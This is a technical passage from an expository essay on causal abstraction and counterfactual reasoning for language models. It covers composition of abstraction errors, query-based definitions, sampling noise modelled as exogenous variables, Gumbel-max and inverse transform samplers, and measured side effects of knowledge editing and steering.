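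The discrepancy arises because the same pairing must be used for every intervention. Their definition of exact abstraction therefore compares distributions, while their approximate version compares runs, as uniform transformation does. Choosing a new pairing for each intervention would make the two versions agree, but we could no longer detect that the switch reverses each toss.

### Mechanisms as tables of probabilities

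In all these models, the randomness comes from the exogenous variables, and every mechanism is a deterministic function. A mechanism can also be random itself if it is a Markov kernel, which is a table with one row for each combination of values of a variable's direct causes. Each row lists the probability of each value the variable can take. For the light in the room, R = 1 has probability 1/2 in the row for B = 0 and probability 1 in the row for B = 1. These probabilities include the effect of daylight, so daylight no longer needs its own variable.

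The probability of a complete state is the product of the matching entries, one from each variable's table. Setting a variable from outside means replacing its table with one that gives the chosen value probability 1. A kernel from X to Y can be chained with a kernel from Y to Z by multiplying them and summing over the values of Y, which gives a kernel from X to Z.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) takes probabilities and kernels as its basic objects, rather than structural equations. Its map between the two models also determines how the kernels translate, so no separate ω is needed.

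Kernels contain less information than functions with noise. In the coin machine, the table for the display has two rows, one for each position of the switch, and both give heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. The high-level model in which the switch does nothing has the same table. Someone who has only the kernels therefore cannot distinguish the two models. This does not affect the answers to interventional questions, but it makes counterfactual ones unanswerable.

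### How errors add up over several steps

People usually simplify a large model in stages, checking each version against the one before. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if every stage is an exact transformation, the last version is an exact transformation of the original. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that small errors at each stage do not guarantee a small error overall.

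In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Each has settings from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the room temperature T also runs from 1 to 100. In the reference model, M, its kernel has three cases:

- If both air conditioners are at 100, the probability of T = n is proportional to 1/n².
- If only the first is at 100, it is proportional to 1/n³.
- If the first is at any other setting, it is proportional to 1/100ⁿ.

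The chance of a room temperature above 1 is about 39 per cent in the first case, 17 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in the third.

A first simplification, M′, removes the influence of the second air conditioner, so its prediction averages over that machine's settings. A second, M″, also removes the influence of the first. Rischel and Weichwald set both machines to 100 and compare the predictions. The table gives their KL divergences in nats and the errors under their own measure. The total variation distances follow from the same kernel.

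| Comparison | KL divergence | Rischel and Weichwald's error | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| M with M′ | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| M′ with M″ | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| M with M″ | 1.52 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Each step's KL divergence looks acceptable, but the divergence of the composite is two and a half times their sum. M gives a 39 per cent chance of a room temperature above 1, and M″ gives about 1.2 per cent. (The paper gives 0.01 per cent, which doesn't fit its own kernel.) Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases in which both steps have arbitrarily small KL divergence but the composite's is arbitrarily large.

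The reason lies in which model supplies the average. The log ratio of M to M″ is the log ratio of M to M′ plus that of M′ to M″, so

KL(M‖M″) = KL(M‖M′) + the average under M of ln(M′/M″)

The last term is 1.30 nats. The divergence of the second step averages the same log ratio under M′ instead of M, and is only 0.39 nats. The averages differ because the second simplification makes high room temperatures far too improbable, and M predicts those temperatures often while M′ rarely does.

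Rischel and Weichwald's measure is the largest value, across high-level interventions, of the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It composes because it obeys the triangle inequality and because passing two distributions through the same kernel never moves them further apart. By the triangle inequality, the distance from M to M″ is at most the distance from M to M′ plus the distance from M′ to M″.

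The outcome of any intervention on M″ can be predicted by running M″ itself, or by translating the intervention down to M′, running M′ and translating the outcome back up. These two predictions differ by at most the error of the second step. A third prediction comes from going all the way down to M and back. It differs from the prediction through M′ by at most the error of the first step, because both use the same translations between M′ and M″, which can't magnify the difference. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps.

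KL divergence has the second property but lacks the first, while total variation has both and would serve equally well. The obvious policy is to use one of the composable measures to control a series of simplifications and, if rare outcomes matter, to then compute the KL divergence once, directly between the final model and the original. That final check is impossible when the original is too large to run or no longer available, which leaves only the step-by-step bounds.

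Rischel and Weichwald also criticise Beckers and colleagues for requiring a distance between high-level states. Choosing a distance means deciding how much each high-level variable matters before knowing whether the variables are any good. It also complicates composition, because Beckers and colleagues' bound for an approximation followed by an abstraction contains a factor that depends on how much τ can stretch distances. The criticism is fair for exploratory work, but a researcher who cares about the size of numerical errors will want a distance. If a network should answer 14, a purely statistical measure gives the same score to a high-level model that always predicts 15 as to one that always predicts 114.

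### Abstraction as agreement between queries

By the 2020s there were several overlapping definitions of causal abstraction. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) reviews those of Rubenstein and colleagues, those of Beckers and Halpern, and others that use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Lorenz and Tull use category theory to unify many of these definitions under one rule.

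Their basic unit is the query, a question that a causal model can answer, such as "how likely is each outcome if someone sets these variables?" The answer is a stochastic channel, which is a Markov kernel from the inputs of the whole question to its outputs. Let Q_L be a low-level query and Q_H the high-level query paired with it. They are consistent if, for every low-level input x and every high-level outcome y,

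Σ Q_L(y′ | x) = Q_H(y | τ(x))

where the sum runs over all low-level outcomes y′ that τ translates into y. As in the original abstraction condition, it must make no difference whether one translates before or after running the model. Lorenz and Tull define an abstraction as a translation of states and queries that satisfies this rule throughout.

Queries can be translated in either direction. An exact transformation translates upward, from each low-level intervention to a high-level one, but Lorenz and Tull consider the downward direction more fundamental. For the bulbs, the high-level query "how likely is light if someone sets B?" becomes "how likely is light if someone sets both bulbs?" Both models give light a probability of 1/2 if both bulbs are off and 1 for the other three inputs, so the rule holds. No high-level query translates into switching off a single bulb. Leaving out that case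 makes the definition tidier, but it also makes it easier to overlook that the merged model can't predict what happens when one bulb fails.

Different kinds of query produce different kinds of abstraction. If the queries set variables directly and each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the result is a constructive abstraction. Lorenz and Tull give the example, taken from Beckers and Halpern, of a vote by 99 people. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the proposal passes. Setting the first group's total to 20 corresponds to setting its 33 votes in any way that produces 20 yeses. All these ways lead to the same result because whether the proposal passes depends only on the number of yes votes.

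Interchange queries take the values to insert from runs on other inputs, as in the addition network. This gives a weaker condition, because it covers only values that the low-level model produces. The definition also allows random mechanisms, in which case the source run has a random outcome.

To answer a counterfactual query, one runs the model several times with the same noise but different interventions, and takes the joint distribution of all the outcomes. The high-level model of the coin machine fails on this kind of query. If the query compares the displays for the same toss with the switch in each of its two positions, the real machine always gives one heads and one tails, while in the high-level model the two displays always agree. Each display taken alone still shows heads half the time, so the models differ only in the joint distribution.

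Lorenz and Tull base this part of their framework on a definition that Xia and Bareinboim proposed in 2024. The researcher lists the counterfactual queries of interest, and the high-level model is consistent if it gives the right answer, after translation by τ, to every query on the list. The list can range from a single interventional query to every counterfactual. For the coin machine, the high-level model passes if the list has only a separate query for each switch position, but fails if the joint query is added. This is probably the most practical of the definitions for someone who wants a model for a known purpose. However, consistency covers only the listed queries, so a report of it means little without the list.

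The definitions also differ in where they let chance enter:

| Definition | What must agree | Place of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation, Rubenstein and colleagues | The distribution after each allowed intervention | Exogenous variables |
| Uniform transformation, Beckers and Halpern | The outcome for each exogenous setting | Exogenous variables, with any distribution |
| Approximate abstraction, Beckers and colleagues | Paired runs, up to an average distance | Exogenous variables |
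| Transformation with error, Rischel and Weichwald | The distribution after each high-level intervention, up to an error | Mechanisms |
| Exact, constructive and interchange abstraction, Lorenz and Tull | The answer to each interventional or interchange query | Mechanisms |
| Counterfactual abstraction, Lorenz and Tull, and Xia and Bareinboim's consistency | Joint outcomes under the same noise | Exogenous variables only |
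| Distributed abstraction, Lorenz and Tull | The outcome of each intervention in new coordinates | None: mechanisms are deterministic |

The last row, distributed abstraction, matters most for work on neural networks. Here a high-level variable corresponds to a direction across many neurons, as in the study of Llama's addition. Lorenz and Tull first apply an invertible map that rewrites all the low-level variables in new coordinates, then look for a constructive or interchange abstraction there. To work out the mechanisms in the new coordinates, they need each old mechanism to be a function. This is true of a forward pass but not of a model whose variables include randomly drawn tokens, so their account of distributed abstraction doesn't yet cover sampled text.

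One way round the problem is to replace each random mechanism with a function and a separate source of noise. Lorenz and Tull count this refinement as an especially strict form of abstraction, in which the kernel is the high-level description and the function with its noise is the low-level one. The replacement always preserves the kernel's probabilities, but there is usually more than one way to make it. For example, the display's table fits both a machine whose switch reverses every toss and one whose switch does nothing.

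## Treating sampling noise as an exogenous variable

Random token selection can be written as a deterministic function of noise in more than one way, and a language model's sampler already implements one of them. The sampler is a short program that takes the next-token distribution and a random number, and it always returns the same token for the same two inputs. A causal model of text generation can therefore consist entirely of deterministic functions, with all the randomness in one exogenous noise variable per step.

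### The token equation

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, writes the mechanism for each generated token as

w_i = Sample( P(· | w_1, …, w_{i−1}), r_i )

where w_1 to w_{i−1} are the prompt and the tokens generated so far, P is the distribution that the network computes from them, and r_i is a random number between 0 and 1. All values of r_i are equally likely, and each r_i is independent of the others and of the prompt. The prompt and the random numbers are exogenous, and the generated tokens are endogenous. Substituting each equation into the next turns the whole text into a function of the prompt and a list of random numbers. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) builds on the same idea.

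Texts vary in length, so a causal model must specify how many token variables to include. Simmons sets a maximum length and gives every position after the stop token the value "empty". Ravfogel and colleagues allow infinitely many token variables but rule out causal chains that extend back infinitely, so each setting of the noise determines exactly one text. They also treat the network's weights as endogenous variables, so editing the weights is an intervention like any other.

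The main argument for this model is that it makes every mechanism a function without changing any probabilities. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) call a sampler distortion-free if its random number selects each token with exactly the probability that the network gives it, whatever the distribution. They prove that such a sampler, fed with independent random numbers, produces texts with exactly the language model's own distribution. Because every mechanism is a function, researchers can also apply Beckers and Halpern's run-by-run condition to sampled text, and random tokens are no longer an obstacle to Lorenz and Tull's distributed abstraction.

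A second argument is that the noise variables stand for actual numbers in the computer. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, imagine two copies of a language model that start with the same text and the same random number generator state. The same text gives both copies the same distribution, and the same generator state gives them the same random number, so they choose the same token. Their texts and generator states then still match, so they also choose the same token at every later step.

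In a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, a provider generates text from a secret sequence of random numbers, and anyone who has the sequence can later test whether a text correlates with it. With their better sampler, they needed 35 tokens to reliably detect text generated by the language models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, even after random edits to between 40 and 50 per cent of the tokens. With Alpaca-7B, they could detect only about a quarter of the responses, because its next-token distributions were more concentrated. If the network gives a token a probability of 0.99, almost any random number would have produced it, so the token provides very little information about the noise.

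In practice, r_i comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random, and Beckers would leave it out of the causal model.

### Inverse transform sampling

The simplest version of Sample is inverse transform sampling. The program puts the tokens in a fixed order and divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then returns the token whose segment contains r, which is the first token k for which F_k > r, where F_k = p_1 + … + p_k.

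The colour example from earlier has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the segments are as follows, for two possible orders:

| Token | Probability | Segment, "blue" first | Segment, "green" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.665 | 0 to 0.665 | 0.335 to 1 |
| "purple" | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 | 0.090 to 0.335 |
| "green" | 0.090 | 0.910 to 1 | 0 to 0.090 |

Suppose the random number r is 0.70 and the sampler, which lists "blue" first, returns "purple". If a researcher then overwrites an activation and the probability of "blue" rises to 0.75, the same r gives "blue". Since the noise hasn't changed, the change to the network must have caused the new token.

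With "green" first, r = 0.70 gives "blue" even without the intervention. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that inverse transform sampling is distortion-free for any order of the tokens, so the order a program uses cannot be inferred from any number of samples. Chatzi and colleagues point out the same ambiguity for samplers in general. Gumbel-max sampling, which adds separate noise to each token's logit, gives the same token probabilities as inverse transform sampling but can give different counterfactuals.

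Truncation also affects which token a given noise value selects. If the sampler keeps only the two most probable tokens, the probability of "blue" rises to 0.731, and r = 0.70 gives "blue" in the first order as well. A causal model with noise variables therefore has to specify the whole sampling procedure. Simmons notes that the token equation covers the common ways of discarding unlikely tokens, but that procedures that search over whole sequences need a more complicated treatment.

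The equation also assumes that P depends only on the text, but batching can shift the logits slightly. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the generator's seed doesn't prevent this. If the shift moves the boundaries between segments so that one random number in 10,000 gives a different token, about 10 per cent of replays of a 1,000-token text will differ from the original. For exact replay, the researcher must control the batch or add it to the model as another exogenous variable.

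### Comparison with neural causal models

This construction resembles a neural causal model. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model as a causal model with neural networks as its mechanisms and random numbers between 0 and 1 as its exogenous variables. Researchers use it to stand in for an unknown system, such as the causes of a disease, and train the networks until the model reproduces the data they collected.

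Xia and colleagues prove that for any causal model with finitely many variables and values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three of Pearl's levels. Noise as simple as r_i is therefore no real restriction. Finding the right neural causal model is harder. They also prove that matching the observed data almost never guarantees the right answers about interventions, so researchers have to add assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables affect which.

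Like a neural causal model, a language model with its sampler combines a neural network with uniform noise, but the sampler's noise is simpler. In a neural causal model, two variables can share a noise variable, which represents a hidden common cause. A sampler draws a new number at every step, so no two tokens share a noise variable.

Suppose that after "purple" the network gives "lavender" a probability of 0.6, "grapes" 0.3 and "plums" 0.1, and the sampler puts them in that order. If the sampler draws a new random number for each word, "lavender" follows "purple" in 60 per cent of runs, whether the sampler chose "purple" or a researcher inserted it. A faulty sampler that used one number, r, for both words would choose "purple" only when r was between 0.665 and 0.910. No number in that range gives "lavender", and "grapes" would follow about 96 per cent of the time. If a researcher inserted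 "purple", r could take any value, and "lavender" would follow in 60 per cent of runs.

Xia and colleagues prove that when no two variables share noise, the observed frequencies and the causal diagram together determine the effects of every intervention. Someone who knows how often a language model produces each text can therefore predict the effect of inserting a token, as long as the sampler sometimes produces that token without intervention.

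The noise in a neural causal model stands for unknown influences, and nobody can look up its value for a particular patient. But the engineer who runs a language model knows the exact distribution of r_i and can record or set each value. In Xia and colleagues' general definition, the noise is an input to the networks, so training determines how it affects each variable. A language model's noise enters only after the forward pass, through a rule that a programmer wrote and that training does not change. The version in Xia and colleagues' experiments is closer to this, since the network computes a probability and a fixed rule with Gumbel noise picks the value, although noise that represents hidden common causes still passes through the network.

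### Simmons's coin toss

Simmons uses the token equation to apply causal abstraction to sampled text, in order to say when a language model simulates something else, such as a fair coin. On Simmons's account, a language model simulates a fair coin for a particular observer if that observer's causal model of the coin is an abstraction of the language model together with its sampler.

The observer's model of the coin has two variables. The exogenous variable S is the state of the coin before the toss, which is either heads-causing or tails-causing, each with probability 1/2. The endogenous variable X is the face on which the coin lands, and S determines X. The toss is deterministic in this model and seems random only because people don't know S when they toss the coin.

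The observer can think of three prompts: "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin". Whatever the value of S, the observer picks one of them at random, with equal probability, and has no control over r. The abstraction map τ translates the token "Heads" as the face H and "Tails" as T. Write M_O(Pr_O) for the distribution of X in the coin model, and M_L(Pr_L) for the distribution of the language model's output over all prompts and random numbers. The language model simulates the coin for this observer if

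M_O(Pr_O) = τ(M_L(Pr_L))

This has the form of Rubenstein and colleagues' condition for an exact transformation, applied only to the case without intervention. Simmons also allows an approximate match, within a chosen distance.

In each of Simmons's four examples, the network's probabilities are the same for all three prompts, and "top-2" means the sampler draws from the two most probable tokens.

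| Example | Network's probabilities | Sampler | Total variation distance | Simulates a fair coin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Always the top token | 0.500 | No |
| 1 | "Heads" 0.51, "Tails" 0.49 | Top-2 | About 0.011 | Approximately |
| 2 | "Heads" 0.9, "Tails" 0.1 | Top-2 | 0.4 | No |
| 2 | "Heads" 0.5, "Tails" 0.5 | Top-2 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | "Heads" 0.5, "Tails" 0.5 | Top-2 | 0 | Yes |
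| 3 | "H" 0.5, "T" 0.5 | Top-2 | Undefined | No |
| 4 | "Heads" 0.5, "Tails" 0.5 | Top-2 | 0 | Yes |

Simmons measured the two distances in the first example by running the samplers. The second measurement was 0.0106 ± 0.0030, and the exact value is 0.01. The other distances follow from the probabilities. The first example is a good reason to include the sampler in the low-level model, since the same network almost succeeds with one sampler and fails badly with another. In the second example, the sampler is suitable but the network is too biased.

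The failure in the third example is arguably the observer's fault, because the language model writes "H" and "T", which τ doesn't translate. The simulation succeeds if the observer adds them to τ. Adding them is harmless here, because anyone would read "H" as heads. But an observer who could choose τ freely after seeing the output could also count "cat" as heads and "dog" as tails.

The fourth example shows a successful case in full. Each prompt has probability 1/3 and leads to "Heads" half the time, so it contributes 1/6 to the probability of H. The three prompts together give H a probability of 1/2, which matches the coin.

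Averaging over the prompts weakens the condition. A language model could always answer "Heads" to "flip a coin", always answer "Tails" to "toss a coin", and split evenly on "simulate a coin". It would satisfy the equation exactly, even though most of the randomness would come from the observer's choice of prompt. Testing each prompt separately would reveal this.

### Adding interventions to the coin

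Simmons lists two interventions on the coin, setting S to heads-causing or to tails-causing, which a person could do by placing the coin with the desired face up. The examples omit both, under the assumption that the observer never intervenes. They therefore compare frequencies, which any device with two equally likely outputs would match, and don't test whether the language model reproduces the coin's causal structure.

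The observer could express these interventions in prompts. If the prompt says that someone has placed the coin heads up, the answer should always be "Heads". Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, so the match can only be approximate unless the sampler discards every other token. The observer must also check each intervention separately, whereas Simmons's formula averages the prompts over interventions as well as over states of the coin. If the observer placed the coin heads up half the time and tails up otherwise, a language model that ignored the placement and answered at random would still have the right average.

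Interventions inside the network would require more detailed models on both sides. Simmons's low-level model has no variables between the prompt and the token, and the coin model has none between S and X to which an activation could correspond. One could add a variable K for whether the coin is fair or has two heads, and hypothesize that the activations at some location in the network hold the value of K. Those activations would become endogenous variables, and τ would need a part that translates them into K. The researcher would also need a list of allowed interventions, which Geiger and colleagues made an explicit part of each causal model in 2021.

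The noise also needs a translation, which the map τ_U from Beckers and Halpern's run-by-run condition can supply. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) also uses this map. For the coin, τ_U has to translate both the prompt and r. It translates the prompt into the kind of coin the prompt mentions. If the sampler puts "Heads" before "Tails", τ_U can translate any r below 0.5 as heads-causing and any other r as tails-causing.

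A researcher could then run an interchange intervention with a known random number, such as r = 0.55. Suppose the base prompt is a request to toss a two-headed coin and the source prompt is a request to toss a fair one. After the swap, the high-level model has a fair coin in a state that causes tails, so it predicts tails. If the network now gives "Heads" a probability of 0.5, the sampler returns "Tails", as predicted, but if that probability is 0.6, the sampler returns "Heads" and the prediction fails.

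The same error occurs for every r between 0.5 and 0.6, so the two models give different outputs in 10 per cent of runs. This is also the total variation distance between their distributions. The two figures are always equal when there are two outcomes and both models put them in the same order. The opposite swap, from the two-headed coin into the fair one, should give "Heads" whatever r is.

### Exogenous variables made of text

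Exogenous variables can also be pieces of text. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) introduces sequence-driven structural causal models, in which the user draws a diagram of the variables and lists the sentences each one can take. A language model supplies the mechanisms. To set a variable, the program joins the sentences of its direct causes and computes the language model's probability for each allowed sentence as a continuation. It then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1 and samples a sentence from them.

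In a small example with GPT-2, the exogenous variables are the names of a narrator and a friend. The weather affects whether the narrator goes to the gym or runs outside, and whether the narrator's marathon time improves. The user can reverse the arrows in the diagram so that the choice of exercise and the marathon time affect the weather, even though this is implausible, because the diagram determines which sentences the language model receives.

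Bynum and Cho also count the training data as a common ancestor of every variable. After training, the weights are the same for every sample, so they can't make one draw depend on another, but they can give the mechanisms shared biases.

The main application is a test for statistical methods that estimate causal effects. It uses 14 variables to describe breast cancer patients, and four of them are exogenous: age, medical condition, medication and menopausal status. The treatment variable is the level of a protein called PD-L1 in the tumour, and the outcome is the choice of therapy. With text from Llama-3-8b, one standard method explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in average effects across datasets when it had all the variables, but only 84.8 per cent when the four exogenous ones were hidden. Exogenous text can thus be a common cause of several variables, while each of the sampler's random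 numbers directly affects only one token.

This construction does not include the sampler's own draw, r, among the exogenous variables. To answer a counterfactual question, the program keeps the exogenous sentences and everything the change doesn't affect, then redraws the rest. In the marathon example, suppose the weather was cold and the narrator's time improved. If the user asks what would have happened in cold weather, the program may return that the time got worse, even though the weather was already cold. A model that included r among its exogenous variables would return that the time improved, as it did originally.

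The breast cancer test avoids this problem because its outcome is the log probability of a therapy, not a sampled therapy. The outcome is also the only variable after the treatment, so nothing random remains once the earlier text is fixed. If the program had to sample more sentences between the treatment and the outcome, it would need to reuse the sampler's noise to give a consistent answer.

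## Replaying the noise to generate counterfactual text

If the causal model includes the sampler's noise as a variable, a researcher can change the prompt, an earlier token or the network, then generate the text again with the noise from the original run. The new text is what the original run would have produced under that change.

Chatzi and colleagues replay the noise without storing it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, their sampler needs 100,000 noise values at every step. Their program stores only the state of the random number generator, which takes 16 whole numbers per step in PyTorch, and regenerates the noise from that. Restarting from the original seed would not be enough, because the program takes the text up to the changed word as input and generates only the rest. The first new token would get the noise that was used for the first token of the original answer.

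### Gumbel-max sampling

Most work on counterfactual text uses the Gumbel-max sampler, which picks

token = argmax over i of ( z_i / T + g_i )

where z_i and T are as in the softmax formula and argmax means "the token with the largest value". Each g_i is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value of at most x is exp(−exp(−x)). A program can produce one by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). Nine in ten values lie between −1.1 and 3.0.

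This rule gives each token exactly its softmax probability. Write a_i for z_i / T. Token i wins if its sum takes some value x and every other sum is below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and integrating over x, gives

∫ exp(a_i − x) · exp( −exp(−x) · Σ_j exp(a_j) ) dx = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

In the colour example, suppose T = 1 and the uniform numbers for "blue", "purple" and "green" are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. A researcher then intervenes on the network and raises the logit of "purple" to 2.

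| Token | Noise | Logit before | Sum before | Logit after | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.37 | 2 | **2.37** | 2 | 2.37 |
| "purple" | 1.03 | 1 | 2.03 | 2 | **3.03** |
| "green" | −0.48 | 0 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.48 |

The original run produced "blue", and with the same noise the altered network produces "purple". A new sample from the altered network would be "purple" only 47 per cent of the time. The noise also shows how close the original choice was. The original run would still have produced "blue" if the logit of "purple" had risen by less than about 0.34.

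### Counterfactual stability

Gumbel-max causal models come from medicine. Oberst and Sontag (*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, 2019) wanted to know which patients would have fared differently if a computer's treatment policy had replaced the doctors' decisions. They needed a rule for random outcomes with more than two categories, and inverse transform sampling gave strange results.

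In their example, four outcomes A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and a different treatment changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The observed outcome is B, so the random number was between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the new treatment that range corresponds to C, so the counterfactual outcome is C, even though C has become less likely and the probability of B hasn't changed.

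Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome may change only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor than that of the observed outcome. Let p be the original distribution, q the new one and i the observed outcome. The counterfactual outcome can be some other j only if

q_j / p_j > q_i / p_i

Gumbel-max sampling always meets this condition. If token i is sampled before the change and token j after it, the logit of j must have risen by more than the logit of i, because the noise is the same both times. The token whose logit rises more also has its probability multiplied by a larger factor. In the colour example, the probability of "purple" was multiplied by 1.9 and those of "blue" and "green" by 0.7, so the answer could change from "blue" to "purple" but not to "green".

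The observed token can be replaced even if its own probability rises. If its probability goes from 0.3 to 0.4 while another token's goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the replay may select the other token. Chatzi and colleagues also warn that stability can fail when the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens. A token excluded in the original run may have had a very large noise value. If an intervention pushes a third token off the list of kept tokens, the excluded token can enter the list and be selected, even though its odds against the original token are unchanged.

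### Alternatives to Gumbel noise

With more than two outcomes, other samplers are stable too. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a theorem from the psychology of choice. When there are more than two tokens, and a sampler adds independent noise from one fixed distribution to every logit and picks the token with the largest sum, only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities. The argument is sound, but it assumes the sampler adds noise to logits, which inverse transform sampling doesn't do.

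Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Reusing noise creates a coupling between the draw before an intervention and the draw after it. They prove that, with Gumbel-max sampling, both draws give token i with probability

1 / ( 1 + Σ_{j≠i} max( p_j / p_i , q_j / q_i ) )

Suppose an intervention makes the three colours equally likely. Summing the formula over the colours gives a probability of 0.635 that the replayed token agrees with the original. The best possible coupling would reach 0.668, which is 1 minus the total variation distance, and independent draws would agree a third of the time. Lorberbom and colleagues show that Gumbel-max sampling always achieves at least half of the best possible agreement, and that no single sampler can achieve the best agreement for every pair of distributions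 over three outcomes.

They therefore train the sampler for a specific purpose. Their main version first draws a hidden group at random. A neural network gives each group its own outcome probabilities, which must average to the required distribution across groups, and Gumbel noise then selects the outcome. In one test, they estimated the difference in score between two distributions when the scores followed no order. The variance of the estimate was 0.21 with the trained sampler, 0.50 with Gumbel-max and 0.91 with inverse transform sampling. When the score was the number of the outcome, inverse transform sampling gave the lowest possible variance, 8.14, while the trained sampler gave 8.76 and Gumbel-max 14.02.

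A sampler tuned this way helps estimate averages, but it doesn't show what a deployed language model would have written, because that depends on the sampler the model actually used. Researchers can replay that sampler if they have its code, and otherwise have to assume one.

### Recovering noise from a finished text

Often the noise is gone and only the text remains. Ravfogel and colleagues handle this case with hindsight sampling, which draws noise from its posterior distribution, meaning its distribution given the text. With the temperature at 1, the procedure is as follows:

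1. Run the original network on the text before a given token to get the logits.
2. Draw the winning sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ_j exp(z_j).
3. For every other token, draw a sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the winning sum.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its sum. What remains is the noise.
5. Repeat this for every position, then generate a new text from the changed network with the recovered noise. Beyond the end of the original text, draw fresh noise.

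The second step doesn't depend on which token had the largest sum, because with Gumbel noise the value of the largest sum is independent of which token has it. The third step ensures that the observed token has the largest sum.

Suppose we know only that the model answered "blue". The shift in the second step is ln(e² + e + 1), or 2.41. If every draw lands on its median, the winning sum is 2.77, and the sums for "purple" and "green" are 1.15 and 0.28. The recovered noise is therefore 0.77, 0.15 and 0.28. If we raise the logit of "purple" to 2, its sum becomes 2.15, so "blue" still wins.

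The recorded noise in the table gave "purple" for the same intervention. The two results are consistent because the table contains only one of the many sets of noise values compatible with "blue". Over many repetitions, hindsight sampling gives "blue" 70 per cent of the time, "purple" 30 per cent and "green" never. Knowing only a run's text therefore leaves a distribution over counterfactual texts, which recording the noise reduces to a single text.

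### Side effects of editing a network

If the network is unchanged, the recovered noise reproduces the original text exactly. Any difference within the length of the original therefore comes from the intervention, and Ravfogel and colleagues used this to test how precise common interventions are. They worked with GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B and studied three kinds of intervention:

- Knowledge editing changes a few weights to alter one fact. They moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome and koalas from Australia to New Zealand, both in GPT2-XL.
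- Steering changes activations while the network runs. One version was meant to make Llama more truthful, and another shifted activations typical of men's biographies towards those typical of women's.
- Instruction tuning is further training on examples of following instructions. They compared Llama 3 with its published instruction-tuned version.

For each intervention, they gave the original network the first five words of each of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, let it continue for up to 25 tokens, and then generated the counterfactual continuations. Few of these sentences have anything to do with museums, koalas or gender, so a precise intervention should leave nearly all of the continuations unchanged.

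Knowledge editing changed the text least, with a typical edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent of the text's length. In a random sample of five texts for each edit, four were unchanged. In the sample for the koala edit, the fifth text described a species native to Mexico and Central America, which became native to Switzerland and Italy after the edit. The other interventions changed more of the text. For example, instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player and moved another man's birth date from 28 to 24 October 1935.

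They also tested the Louvre edit on 75 texts about the Louvre in Paris. The counterfactual mentioned Rome in 54.6 per cent of cases and still mentioned Paris in 45.4 per cent. Three of the 13 prompts already contained the word "Paris", which may explain some of those failures. When the edit worked, it often changed other details too. In one text, Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308, and in the counterfactual Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

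These results are good evidence that the interventions have side effects, but edit distance is a poor measure of their size. A tiny change in the logits can change which of two nearly tied tokens is sampled, and every later token is then conditioned on a different text. The noise is also tied to positions rather than words, so if the counterfactual contains one extra token early on, each later word is paired with the noise that originally selected its neighbour. This misalignment alone can make the texts diverge.

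### Changing a word in the text

Chatzi and colleagues change the text without changing the network. In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a golden island and ends up alone. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words with fresh noise, but stayed the same for more than a sentence with the original noise. In this second version, Maeve then used her wish to bring back a lost love, and the story ended happily. Since the noise and the network were the same as before, only the new name can have caused the happy ending.

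They repeated the comparison with answers to 2,000 questions from real users, replacing one random token in the first or second half of each answer. For both Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct, continuations generated with replayed noise were closer to the original than those generated with fresh noise. This was also true when the sampler discarded unlikely tokens, although stability is no longer guaranteed in that case.

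Replay can also reveal biases that averages don't show. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Yet the median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical. The sample is small, and the result describes associations in one language model rather than real incomes.

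### Sharing noise between language models

Two different language models can also share noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of model as a variable in the causal model and intervenes on it while holding the prompt and the noise fixed. Sharing the noise doesn't change either model's distribution of answers, but it prevents one model from scoring better because it drew more favorable noise.

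The saving follows from a simple identity. If R₁ and R₂ are the two models' scores, then

variance of R₁ − R₂ with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of the scores under shared noise

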